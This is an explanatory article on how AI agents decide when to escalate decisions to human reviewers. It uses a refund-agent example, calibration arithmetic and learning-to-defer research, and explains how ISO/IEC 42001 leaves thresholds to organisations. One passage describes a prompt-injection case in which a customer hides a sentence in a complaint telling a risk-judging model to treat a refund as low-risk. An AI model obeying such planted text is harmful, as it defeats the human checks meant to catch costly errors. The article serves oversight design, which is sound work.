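# Human-in-the-loop escalation thresholds for AI agents and how ISO/IEC 42001 treats them

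## What escalation thresholds and ISO/IEC 42001 are

An escalation threshold is a confidence value below which an AI agent must hand a decision to a person instead of carrying it out. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage the AI systems they develop, provide or use, and organisations can be certified as conforming to it.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no escalation threshold. Its controls require an organisation to define processes and roles, monitor its AI systems in operation and keep logs, but none specifies a confidence value or any other point at which an agent must stop and wait for a person. An organisation that wants a threshold has to choose its own, and the standard applies to how it makes, records and checks that choice.

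### Agents, confidence and escalation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a file, as well as producing text. This matters for oversight because a mistaken action can do harm immediately, without anyone first relying on what the system wrote. Escalation means handing a decision or action to a person, the reviewer, who can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect.

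AI agents choose between acting and escalating, usually without saying so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent calls a software tool or commits a change, it has in effect decided not to ask for guidance. In their model, the agent receives a case, predicts the right answer, and estimates the probability that its prediction is correct. It escalates if the estimate is below a threshold and acts otherwise.

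The estimate in the third step is the confidence score, a number meant to be the probability that the agent's decision is correct. A developer can prompt a language model to include this number in its response, or compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output. With a threshold of 0.95, a decision scored 0.93 goes to a reviewer and one scored 0.97 proceeds without review.

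Confidence thresholds depend on calibration, the agreement between an agent's confidence scores and its actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, decisions scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. To check this, an analyst can collect 200 past decisions with scores of about 0.9 and count the correct ones. Around 180 would indicate good calibration at that level. If only 150 were correct, the agent would be overconfident, and many of its wrong decisions would clear a threshold meant to stop them. An underconfident agent sends people work that it could have done correctly itself.

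A useful escalation threshold needs confidence scores that are roughly calibrated and vary from case to case. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and gives every decision a score of 0.7. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they do not separate good decisions from bad ones, so a threshold of 0.6 would escalate nothing and a threshold of 0.8 would escalate everything.

Confidence is only one possible trigger for escalation. Many organisations will want a person to see certain actions however confident the agent is, such as any refund above $500 or any deletion of customer records. A rule based on what the action does, regardless of the confidence score, is an action gate. Organisations can easily use action gates alongside confidence thresholds, but the two fail differently. A threshold can miss errors when the agent is badly calibrated, while an action gate misses every error on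 actions its author did not list.

Writers on human oversight also distinguish two roles. Someone *in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect. Someone *on the loop* watches the agent work and can stop its actions, which otherwise go ahead. If the person does nothing, the refund stays unpaid in the first arrangement and goes out in the second. An escalation threshold combines the two roles. The reviewer is in the loop for decisions below the threshold and at most on the loop for those above it, where often nobody looks at individual decisions.

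Neither phrase occurs in ISO/IEC 42001, which is available in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical national edition. The closest wording is in its guidance on responsible use, which mentions human reviewers who check outputs and have the authority to override decisions. This could describe either position. The standard does use the verb "escalate", but about staff reporting concerns about an AI system to management.

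### The refund example

Suppose a company uses an agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. A wrong decision costs the company $100, whether the agent pays an invalid claim or refuses a valid one. A review by an employee costs $4. These fixed costs are a simplification, since real refunds vary in size and some wrong refusals lose a customer for good. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make the same simplification in their model, where every escalation has one fixed cost, every wrong action has a higher fixed cost, and a correct action costs nothing.

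Suppose also that one day the agent makes the right decision on 920 requests and the wrong one on 80, and that 200 of the 1,000 score below the threshold. Each request then falls into one of four cells. For an escalated request, "right" and "wrong" refer to the decision the agent would have carried out if nobody had intervened.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 140 needless escalations | 60 errors sent to a reviewer |
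| **Not escalated** | 780 correct decisions, no review | 20 missed errors |

The escalation rate is the share of all decisions that go to a person, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. A missed error is a wrong decision that took effect without escalation. A needless escalation is one where the agent was already right. This is clear only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which 140 of the 200 doubtful cases the agent had right.

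Anyone reporting a missed-error rate should state the denominator. The 20 missed errors in the table are 2% of all decisions, 2.5% of the decisions the agent carried out alone, and 25% of the agent's mistakes. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures, and they give very different impressions.

The day's bill is $800 for 200 reviews plus $2,000 for 20 missed errors, or $2,800. The company would have paid $8,000 for 80 errors if it had escalated nothing, and $4,000 if it had reviewed every request. A higher threshold shifts requests from the lower row of the table to the upper one. If the company raised it until 400 requests a day went to reviewers, and the extra 200 contained six more of the agent's mistakes, missed errors would fall to 14, but needless escalations would rise to 334 and the bill to $3,000. A company can therefore escalate too much as well as too little. DosSantos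 DiSorbo and Ju prove that when scores are perfectly calibrated, the cheapest threshold depends only on the costs of a review and a missed error.

Two assumptions in this arithmetic may not hold. The first is that reviewers correct every error they receive. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An error that a reviewer approves costs the company $104, which covers both the review and the damage. It is not a missed error in the sense used here, because the agent escalated it, so a company that tracks only missed errors will not see it.

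The other assumption is that somebody knows the numbers in the lower row. The company can see its escalation rate at the end of any day. To learn how the 800 unreviewed decisions divide into 780 and 20, it must either have someone check a sample or wait for complaints, which customers who receive money by mistake seldom make.

### What kind of document ISO/IEC 42001 is

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards through committees of experts from their national member bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 was published on 18 December 2023, according to IEC (2023), which describes it as the world's first management system standard for AI. Subcommittee SC 42, Artificial intelligence, drafted the standard, according to the foreword of its first edition, ISO/IEC (2023). The subcommittee is part of the two organisations'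 Joint Technical Committee 1 on information technology. National bodies have since adopted the text as their own. The Indian edition dates from July 2024, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, published one in May 2026.

The standard defines a management system as the set of interacting elements through which an organisation establishes policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. In practice, this means who decides what, by which procedure, and with what records. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company can run one combined system for several subjects. The topics of its main clauses include leadership, risk assessment, staff competence, internal audit and the correction of faults. An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or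 modify a risk. An escalation threshold in a refund agent would fit that definition, though none of the 38 controls is an escalation threshold.

A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. The ISO and IEC drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) give the example of a table, which could be required to have four wooden legs (a design requirement) or to pass stated tests of stability and strength (a performance requirement). For the refund agent, a design requirement might be that it shall escalate every decision scored below 0.95, and a performance requirement might be that no more than 1% of its unreviewed decisions shall be wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 has no requirements of either kind. Its requirements apply to the organisation, which must, for example, set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, choose controls accordingly and monitor whether they work.

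There is a reasonable case for letting each organisation set its own threshold. The standard applies to organisations of any size and type, and a number that suits a refund desk with $100 errors would not suit a hospital or a website that recommends films. But conformity alone shows little about how often a given agent consults anyone. One retailer could set its threshold at 0.80 and another at 0.99, and both could conform, provided each had assessed its risks, justified its controls and kept the records.

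ISO/IEC state in the same drafting rules that a standard does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can make it mandatory by referring to it. A retailer might therefore adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because a large customer demands it, or without any outside pressure.

In ISO/IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as objectively verifiable criteria from which an organisation may not deviate if it claims conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without necessarily ruling out others. An organisation can depart from a recommendation and still conform.

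ISO/IEC 42001 uses both "shall" and "should" for its controls. One annex states each control with "shall", for instance that the organisation shall define and document the processes for responsible use of AI systems. A second annex repeats almost all of the controls with "should" and adds guidance on carrying them out, which is where human oversight comes up. But the "shall" in the first annex is conditional. According to the text reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, organisations need not use every listed control and can design their own. They must, however, produce a statement of applicability, a document that lists the controls they need and justifies those they include or exclude.

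The drafting rules forbid vague phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in a requirement, because nobody can verify them. ISO/IEC 42001 largely meets that demand by requiring things an outsider can look for, such as a documented process, an assigned responsibility or a retained record. An outsider can therefore check whether the refund company has written down a threshold and follows it. It is much harder to tell from the text of the standard whether 0.95 was a sensible value, and the answer depends on the company's own risk criteria and data.

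Certification is how an organisation shows outsiders that it conforms. ISO defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Certification is only possible against a document that contains requirements. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* calls such documents Type A management system standards, while Type B standards only offer guidance. It lists the AI management system standard as Type A.

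An organisation usually supports a claim of conformity with an audit, a systematic and independent comparison of what it does with a set of criteria. ISO calls an organisation's audit of itself a first-party audit. Second- and third-party audits are external, and only a third-party audit can lead to a certificate. Separate certification bodies issue certificates. ISO does not, so the phrase "certified by ISO" is always a mistake. Accreditation bodies may confirm that a certification body operates according to international standards. Accreditation is voluntary, and a buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a supplier can look up whether the issuer has it. The certificate covers the supplier's management system, so the buyer would have to ask the supplier about the escalation threshold in a particular agent.

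## How the right threshold is calculated

C. K. Chow developed the calculation for character-recognition machines, which could either name a character or reject it as too doubtful. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the machine with the lowest expected loss. In a 1970 paper he analysed the trade-off between the error rate and the rejection rate. The resulting policy, Chow's rule, is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on the weight given to a rejection compared with an error. An escalation threshold applies the same rule to an agent's decisions and sends the rejected cases to a person.

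### A reviewer who is always right

Take a decision that the agent scores at p, and assume good calibration, so that p is its real chance of being right. If the agent acts, the company bears the error cost with probability 1 − p. If the agent escalates to a reviewer who never errs, the company pays for the review and nothing else. Escalation is therefore cheaper when the review cost is less than (1 − p) × error cost, which rearranges to:

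escalate if p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

The refund company's reviews cost $4 and its errors cost $100, so its threshold is 0.96. At that score, acting has a 4% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $4, the same as the cost of a review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a company with $40 reviews and $1,000 errors would also use 0.96.

Suppose the company now runs an improved agent whose scores are calibrated and take only three values. The last three columns of the table give the daily cost of each group of requests if they are all handled by the agent, by a perfect reviewer, or by a reviewer who is right 90% of the time.

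| Score | Requests | Agent's errors | Agent acts | Perfect reviewer | 90% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 7 | $700 | $2,800 | $9,800 |
| 0.94 | 200 | 12 | $1,200 | $800 | $2,800 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | $3,000 | $400 | $1,400 |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | $4,900 | $4,000 | $14,000 |

With a perfect reviewer, the agent should keep the 700 requests scored 0.99 and escalate the other 300. That costs $700 + $800 + $400 = $1,900 a day, against $4,900 with no escalation and $4,000 with full review. Any threshold between 0.94 and 0.99 would have escalated the same 300 requests on this day, but 0.96 is right however the scores are distributed.

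A company can use different thresholds for different requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case. If a wrong decision costs the company the value of the refund, the threshold is 0.80 for a $20 request and 0.996 for a $1,000 one. The higher threshold is hard to use in practice because the company would need thousands of checked cases scored 0.996 to find out whether four in a thousand go wrong, and it probably has few refunds of that size. An action gate that sends every large refund to a person would do almost as well as that threshold.

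The two kinds of mistake may also have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version of the rule for this case, which is to abstain if the expected loss of the best available decision exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose refusing a valid claim costs $300, because the customer leaves, and paying an invalid one costs $100. If the agent is 98% sure a claim is invalid, refusing it has an expected loss of $6. If it is 98% sure a claim is valid, paying it has an expected loss of $2. When escalating costs between $2 and $6, the agent should escalate the first claim and pay the second.

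### A reviewer who is sometimes wrong

Now let the reviewer be right with probability q. Escalating costs the review plus (1 − q) × error cost, and the comparison with acting gives:

escalate if p < q − (review cost ÷ error cost)

This is the earlier formula with q in place of 1. A $4 review is worth buying only where the reviewer is at least four percentage points more likely than the agent to be right. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the same cost structure, with a charge for each of the expert's errors and a fixed fee for asking.

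For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.86. The agent then escalates only the 100 requests scored 0.70, and the daily cost is $700 + $1,200 + $1,400 = $3,300. Keeping the threshold at 0.96 would cost the company $4,900, the same as with no escalation. It would also be paying people to review the 200 requests scored 0.94, which would raise the error rate on those requests from 6% to 10%.

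The threshold and the daily cost both depend on what "right 90% of the time" means. The formula applies to a reviewer who decides each case afresh and gets one in ten wrong, including cases the agent had right. A reviewer who catches 90% of the agent's errors and never overturns a correct decision is far more useful. For that reviewer, the threshold is 1 − 4 ÷ (0.9 × 100), or about 0.956, and the day costs about $2,320. A company that measures its reviewers therefore needs to know both how often they correct a mistake and how often they introduce one. Experiments on human reviewers give some idea of both rates.

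### A fixed number of reviews

A refund team may have time for only 150 reviews a day, even if the formula would send it more. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats this as a limit on the share of cases that a classifier may decline to classify, and credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal policy. Franc and colleagues prove that a threshold is also optimal for their version of the problem, which they had not seen formally defined before. People review the riskiest cases until they reach the limit, and cases tied at the threshold are chosen at random.

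In the example, the perfect reviewer checks all 100 requests scored 0.70 and a random 50 of the 200 scored 0.94, which costs $600. The agent makes 7 errors on the requests scored 0.99 and 9 on the remaining 150 scored 0.94. These errors cost $1,600, bringing the total to $2,200. Up to 300 reviews a day, each extra review would save the company $2, because it costs $4 and avoids an expected loss of $6. The company can use this $2 saving when deciding whether to hire.

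Managers may prefer to fix a maximum error rate for unreviewed decisions. Franc and colleagues show that a threshold is optimal here too. With a limit of 1%, the agent keeps only the 700 requests scored 0.99. With a limit of 2%, it can also keep 175 of those scored 0.94, and the daily cost rises to $2,250. That is $350 a day more than with the threshold calculated from the two prices.

### What inaccurate scores cost

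A team that fills a fixed number of review slots only needs scores that rank cases correctly by risk. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score. With a threshold calculated from costs, the score's value must also be accurate, because the company compares it directly with 0.96.

Suppose the 200 requests that the agent gets right 94% of the time now have a score of 0.97. They clear the threshold, so the company saves $800 on reviews but loses $1,200 to 12 more missed errors, and its daily cost rises from $1,900 to $2,300. The team with 150 slots ranks requests by score, and the order of the three groups has not changed, so it would still pay $2,200. That is $100 less than the company pays with unlimited reviews.

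Underconfidence can cost even more. If the 700 requests that scored 0.99 had scored 0.95 instead, the agent would have escalated every request, at a cost of $4,000.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when every score is off by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. They also show that a uniform bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. An agent that is overconfident by 0.03 and uses a threshold of 0.96 behaves like a calibrated agent that uses 0.93. A company that knows of this bias can cancel it by raising the threshold to 0.99. A single adjustment is not enough when the bias differs between kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A refund agent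 could have one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives an upper limit on the extra cost of inaccurate scores. At the break-even threshold, the extra cost per decision is at most the error cost multiplied by the average gap between the scores and the best estimates that the same evidence would support. In the example, the gap is 0.03 on a fifth of the requests, or 0.006 on average. Inaccurate scores can therefore cost the company at most $0.60 per request, or $600 a day, compared with the actual loss of $400.

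This gap can remain even when an agent is well calibrated, because a calibrated agent may still give every request the same score. Shaikh therefore recommends judging scores by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome (1 for a right decision, 0 for a wrong one). A lower Brier score is better. The agent with three accurate scores gets 0.039, while one that scored all 1,000 requests at their average success rate of 0.951 would get 0.047.

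Confident errors do the most harm. In a simulation, Shaikh gave a growing share of failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When that share reached 30%, accuracy had dropped from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%. A manager who watched only the escalation rate could have mistaken the lower rate for an improvement. Experiments are needed to determine how large such errors are in real agents.

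### Learning where people do better

The formula with q assumes that a reviewer is equally good at every kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption in a method called learning to defer. Earlier training methods gave a model a fixed penalty for each case it declined to decide. In learning to defer, the penalty is the loss from the human's decision on that case, so the model learns to hand over cases where the person does better. The paper proves that a fixed penalty is the special case of a decision-maker whose loss is the same on every case. In its example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment would normally refer them to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

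In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the best possible rule. When asking is free, the model should defer whenever its confidence is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on the same case. A fee for asking lowers this threshold, as in the formula above, except that q now depends on the case. Suppose the refund reviewers are right 98% of the time about damaged goods, where they can study a photograph, but only 65% of the time about parcels that never arrived. The fee lowers the thresholds to 0.94 and 0.61, so the agent should escalate a damaged-goods claim when its confidence is 0.93 but decide a missing-parcel claim itself when its confidence is 0.70.

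Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers on data about criminal reoffending and patients' health. To make one decision-maker unreliable, they flipped 30% of its decisions about one subgroup, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The trained models deferred less often on that subgroup and more often elsewhere, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker outperformed either alone. A cutoff on the model's score cannot adjust deferral by subgroup in this way, because two cases with the same score may belong to different subgroups.

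Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, as a single network in which "defer" is one more possible answer. The two can also be trained separately, with a second model predicting when the expert will be right, but Mozannar and Sontag object that part of the first model's training then goes to cases that the expert will end up deciding. On a set of small photographs, with an expert simulated from real people's labels, joint training raised the accuracy of the whole system from 95.1% to 96.3%. It also raised the share of deferred cases from about 21% to 48%, in an experiment with no penalty for deferring. At the refund company's prices, 100 decisions would need about 28 more reviews, costing $111, to avoid 1.2 errors worth $120, for a net gain of about $9.

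On a set of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the false-positive rates. Adding a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups widened the gap to 0.449 under the method that compares separate confidence estimates. An organisation that adds reviewers to make its decisions fairer should therefore measure the fairness of the combined system.

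Learning to defer requires records of what people decided and what the right answer was, including for cases the agent would have handled itself. A company whose reviewers see only escalated requests lacks records for the other cases, and would have to send reviewers a random sample of them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for deferring to several experts and for controlling how much work each expert receives.

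### Thresholds with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a cutoff without trusting the scores. It uses past cases with known answers, the calibration set, to find a cutoff that achieves a chosen success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one. Their procedure has four steps:

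1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, the program adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each.
2. The researchers collect 400 example situations, mark the correct option in each, and note the probability that the model gave it.
3. They set the cutoff so that the correct option reaches it in slightly more than the desired share of the examples. For a success rate of 85%, that means 341 of the 400.
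4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. If exactly one is left, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person.

The method guarantees at least the chosen probability that the correct option is among those kept. If the person always answers correctly, the robot completes at least that share of its tasks. The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn, so Ren and colleagues tightened the cutoff until the guarantee held with 99% probability for the set they had. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the robot then keeps more options and asks more questions. In the experiments, robots using this method needed 10–24% less help than with the comparison methods.

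The refund agent can pay or refuse, and the scores for the two options add up to 1. Suppose the company uses 1,000 past requests with the same mix as in the table and wants 99% of all requests decided correctly. The procedure gives a cutoff of 0.06. A request scored 0.94 for paying and 0.06 for refusing keeps both options and goes to a person, while a request scored 0.99 for one option keeps only that option and is not escalated. The agent again escalates 300 requests, at a cost of $1,900. If the middle group reports 0.97 instead of 0.94, the cutoff moves to 0.03 and the same 300 requests go to review, so the overconfidence no longer costs the company $400 a day.

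The company still has to choose the success rate based on its costs, because conformal prediction doesn't show which target is better. At 98%, the cutoff would be 0.30, only 100 requests would go to review, and the day would cost $2,300.

The guarantee also covers all cases together, not the unreviewed ones alone. If the target is 95% and the agent handles 70% of cases without help, all the failures could fall within that 70%, making about 7% of the unreviewed decisions wrong. Even when the guarantee holds, success rates can vary by type of request or customer.

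It also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. If they do, a new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old ones, and its chance of landing among the worst 1% is about 1%. This no longer holds if the source changes. If fraudsters learned to write claims that the agent scores at 0.99, and its true success rate in that group fell to 95%, the agent would make 35 errors among those 700 requests instead of 7, and the day would cost $4,700. The agent would still escalate 300 requests, so the company could not detect the problem from the escalation rate. It would have to check a sample of unreviewed decisions and recalibrate with recent cases.

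### Tasks with many steps

A refund is a single decision, but many agents carry out long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. If each of twenty steps has a 0.98 chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With a threshold of 0.96, the agent would never escalate, and about a third of its tasks would fail. For a 95% chance of getting the whole task right, each step would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

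Errors are rarely fully independent. When they tend to occur together, more tasks are error-free, and with steps this reliable the true share of error-free tasks could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. An agent may also notice an early mistake and correct it.

Checking every step may cost more than it saves. Suppose a failed task costs $100. A perfect $4 review of one step raises the chance of success from 66.8% to 68.1%, which is worth only $1.36. A review of the finished task would be worth up to $33, so it would be worthwhile even if it cost $30. But a final review can prevent the harm only if the agent holds back the effects of its actions until then, rather than sending emails or deleting files along the way.

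Ren and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole task. The basic method cannot be applied to each step separately, because what the robot does at one step changes the situations it meets later. They therefore treat each complete example task as one calibration case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. The resulting cutoff applies at every step. Longer tasks offer more chances for a low score, so the cutoff tends to fall, more options pass it, and the robot asks for help more often.

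### Thresholds that change during a task

Shaikh lets the threshold vary from step to step, using optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering information and act. A weak language model works on a task and can hand it over to a stronger one after any step, but cannot take it back. The calculation has the same form when the handover is to a person. Each step yields a signal, such as how widely the weak model spreads its probability over possible next words. These signals update a running estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. The calculation assigns a small penalty to each further step, a fixed penalty to a handover, and a larger one to a wrong answer.

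At the last step there is nothing more to learn, and the threshold is q minus the ratio of the handover cost to the error cost, where q is the stronger model's chance of success. This is the formula for an imperfect reviewer. For earlier steps, Shaikh works backwards from the end, comparing the cost of handing over now with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of everything after it. Shaikh proves that the best policy always has a threshold that depends on how much work remains.

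Two considerations affect that value in opposite ways. When many steps remain, finishing the task is expensive, which favours an early handover. But another step brings evidence about whether the weak model is succeeding, which favours waiting. In a simulation with 40 cheap steps, the threshold rose slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumped to 0.75 at the last step. When each step cost ten times as much, the threshold stayed close to 1 for the first 20 steps, fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose to 0.30 by step 39.

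In the simulation with steps that used little computation, a rule that ignored the value of waiting reached 93.4% accuracy, against 96.0% for the optimal schedule, and used more computation. Its threshold started at 0.83 while the weak model's initial chance of success was 0.60, so it escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. A single constant threshold, tuned to the simulated data, reached 95.8% with the same computation as the optimal schedule. For an organisation that can tune one number on its own records, a changing threshold may not be worth the extra work.

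The proofs assume that the signals from different steps are independent once the eventual outcome is fixed. Shaikh acknowledges that this is false for real language models. A model that has misunderstood a question may write many confident words in a row, and counting each as fresh evidence makes the estimate too extreme. In a simulation with correlated signals, the average cost per task rose from 0.153 to 0.158, still below the 0.166 of a simpler rule that reacted to one signal at a time. Shaikh's one test with real models used a constant threshold, so the changing schedule has been tested only in simulation.

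Shaikh also assumes q is the same for every task, and the test with real models showed why that is unsafe. The stronger model solved 80.9% of 257 programming tasks, but only 56% (54) of the 97 that the weaker model had failed. Human reviewers may likewise do worse on cases that are hard for an agent. The refund company should therefore measure q on escalated requests. If its reviewers were right on only 73% of those, the threshold would be 0.69, and even the requests scored 0.70 would not be worth escalating.

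## How escalation rules are built into agent systems

Most agents in production have points at which a person can step in, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models. The agent may wait for approval before any action with consequences, or act first and show a person the result. It may also run alone until a warning sign appears, such as low confidence or an irreversible action. Few such designs come with measurements of how many errors they stop.

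### One refund from proposal to log entry

Suppose a customer writes that a $620 coffee machine arrived broken. The refund company escalates every refund above $500 and every decision with a confidence score below 0.96. Its agent looks up the order, examines the customer's photograph and proposes a full refund with a confidence score of 0.93. The agent has only produced a request to the payment system, and no money has moved yet.

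A separate program checks the request against both rules. The Agentic AI Lens is guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for people who build agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends running this check at the gateway between the agent and its tools. An agent could misread or ignore rules that were only instructions in its prompt.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the same guidance, warns against letting a language model judge the risk if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent. A customer could hide a sentence in the complaint that tells the model to treat the refund as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends judging the risk with fixed rules, with a model's opinion as an optional addition.

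The $620 refund breaks both of the company's rules, so the program pauses it. In Step Functions, AWS's service for running workflows, the paused task sends an identifier called a token to an approval application. The workflow continues only after the application shows the case to a reviewer and returns the token with the reviewer's answer.

AWS says the reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact, and what the agent has done so far. A reviewer who sees only "refund $620?" has little information to base a decision on. But showing the agent's reasoning first may sway the reviewer, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends getting an independent judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation. The refund company could do both by showing the photograph and order first, asking for a decision, and then displaying the agent's answer. This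 would take longer than clicking "approve", so a review might cost more than $4.

The reviewer can now approve, change or reject the refund. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording such decisions. When a reviewer changes something, the record holds the exact edit, the reason for it, and an optional flag showing whether the decision stayed the same. The flag is useful for checking calibration because the agent's decision was wrong if the reviewer cuts the refund to $300, but right if the reviewer only rewrites a stiff letter to the customer.

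The last step is the log entry. AWS recommends recording who reviewed the case, when they received it and answered, what they decided and why. These records cover only requests that reached a person. CHAP can also record the check itself, with the confidence score, the policy applied and the outcome, even for refunds that went through without review. The company needs those entries to work out later what effect a different threshold would have had.

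Real cases can be more complicated. Shahid and colleagues give an illustrative 15-entry log for one refund case. The agent asks an employee whether to offer a refund or a replacement, then drafts a reply. The employee changes the reply's wording and the amount of a credit, two colleagues vote to allow the new amount, and a different agent issues it.

### One threshold or several

A second threshold lets a company vary how closely people check a decision. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* documents a product for running agents in places such as factories. In its example configuration, an action that would normally need no approval goes ahead if confidence is 0.95 or higher. Between 0.70 and 0.95, the agent asks a person but proceeds if nobody answers within five minutes. Below 0.70, it needs explicit approval.

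CHAP's example policy also has two cut-offs but treats the middle range differently. It requires a full review below 0.70 and a spot check between 0.70 and 0.85, and it lets through most decisions above 0.85. A decision scored 0.90 would therefore go to a person under HiveMQ's example but usually skip review under CHAP's. Both sets of numbers are illustrations. Shahid and colleagues leave calibration to whoever runs the agent and make no claim about what a given score implies.

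Some designs also let an agent decline a case. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent acts within its authorisation, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains beyond it. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) sets separate limits for confidence, risk and authority, so high confidence cannot make up for a lack of authority. For example, a refund agent that is 99% sure a customer deserves an exception to the returns policy may still lack the authority to grant one.

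Declining can be cheaper than escalating when a reviewer would struggle with the case too. Suppose a customer has sent no photograph, and without one a reviewer would be right only 75% of the time. Escalating costs $29, made up of $4 for the review and an expected $25 in errors. If asking the customer for a photograph costs $10 and resolves the case, the agent should ask. For a case that a reviewer would get right 98% of the time, escalating costs $6 and is the better choice. The agent's confidence could be 0.60 in both cases, so a lower cut-off on confidence would not separate them.

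In CHAP, an agent that abstains gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or the limit of its authority. The program that runs the shared workspace records the reason and passes the case to a suitable person or group. At the refund company, a case with a missing photograph could go back to the customer, a contradiction in the returns policy to the policy's author, and a request for an exception to a manager. The protocol also distinguishes abstaining from a timeout or a crash, which many logs do not.

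The agent still supplies the reasons, so an agent that fails to notice a missing document will not report insufficient evidence. CHAP is a draft, and Shahid and colleagues list testing it in real organisations as future work, so nobody yet knows how often agents would pick the right category.

A company can also set a threshold for each type of decision. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes a threshold that stays the same or rises as actions become more severe. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built a system that helps sales staff revise price quotes, with separate thresholds for deciding whether to commit to a quote and whether to involve a manager. They used 300 simulated negotiations to find the lowest thresholds at which at most 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. These were 0.739 for committing and 0.619 for involving a manager.

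These values look low for a 10% error target because a threshold is only the minimum score, and most accepted decisions score higher. In a separate test, 10.6% of the system's automatic answers to the first question were wrong, close to the target. A company that wanted the same error rate from another agent would have to repeat the calculation with that agent's scores.

### Action gates and tiers

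Action gates sort actions by the harm they could do and whether anyone can undo it. AWS recommends three tiers, shown here with examples from the refund company.

| Tier | AWS's description | Refund company example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | Looking up an order |
| Notify | Medium-risk; goes ahead with staff aware of it | Issuing a $15 voucher |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible; needs explicit approval | Paying a $620 refund |

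AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, though it gives no measurements. A company could create this problem by applying AWS's own categories carelessly. The security page lists financial transactions among the higher-risk operations that need strict approval. Almost everything a refund agent does is a financial transaction, so the company would have to divide refunds further, for instance by amount.

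*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order of checks that also covers actions nobody thought to list. The system first blocks forbidden actions, then approves those on a list of safe ones, and sends everything else to a person. If the refund agent gains a new tool for extending warranties, its first uses go to a reviewer because the tool isn't on the safe list. The drawback is that broad categories send reviewers many harmless actions, while narrow ones require someone to keep a long list up to date.

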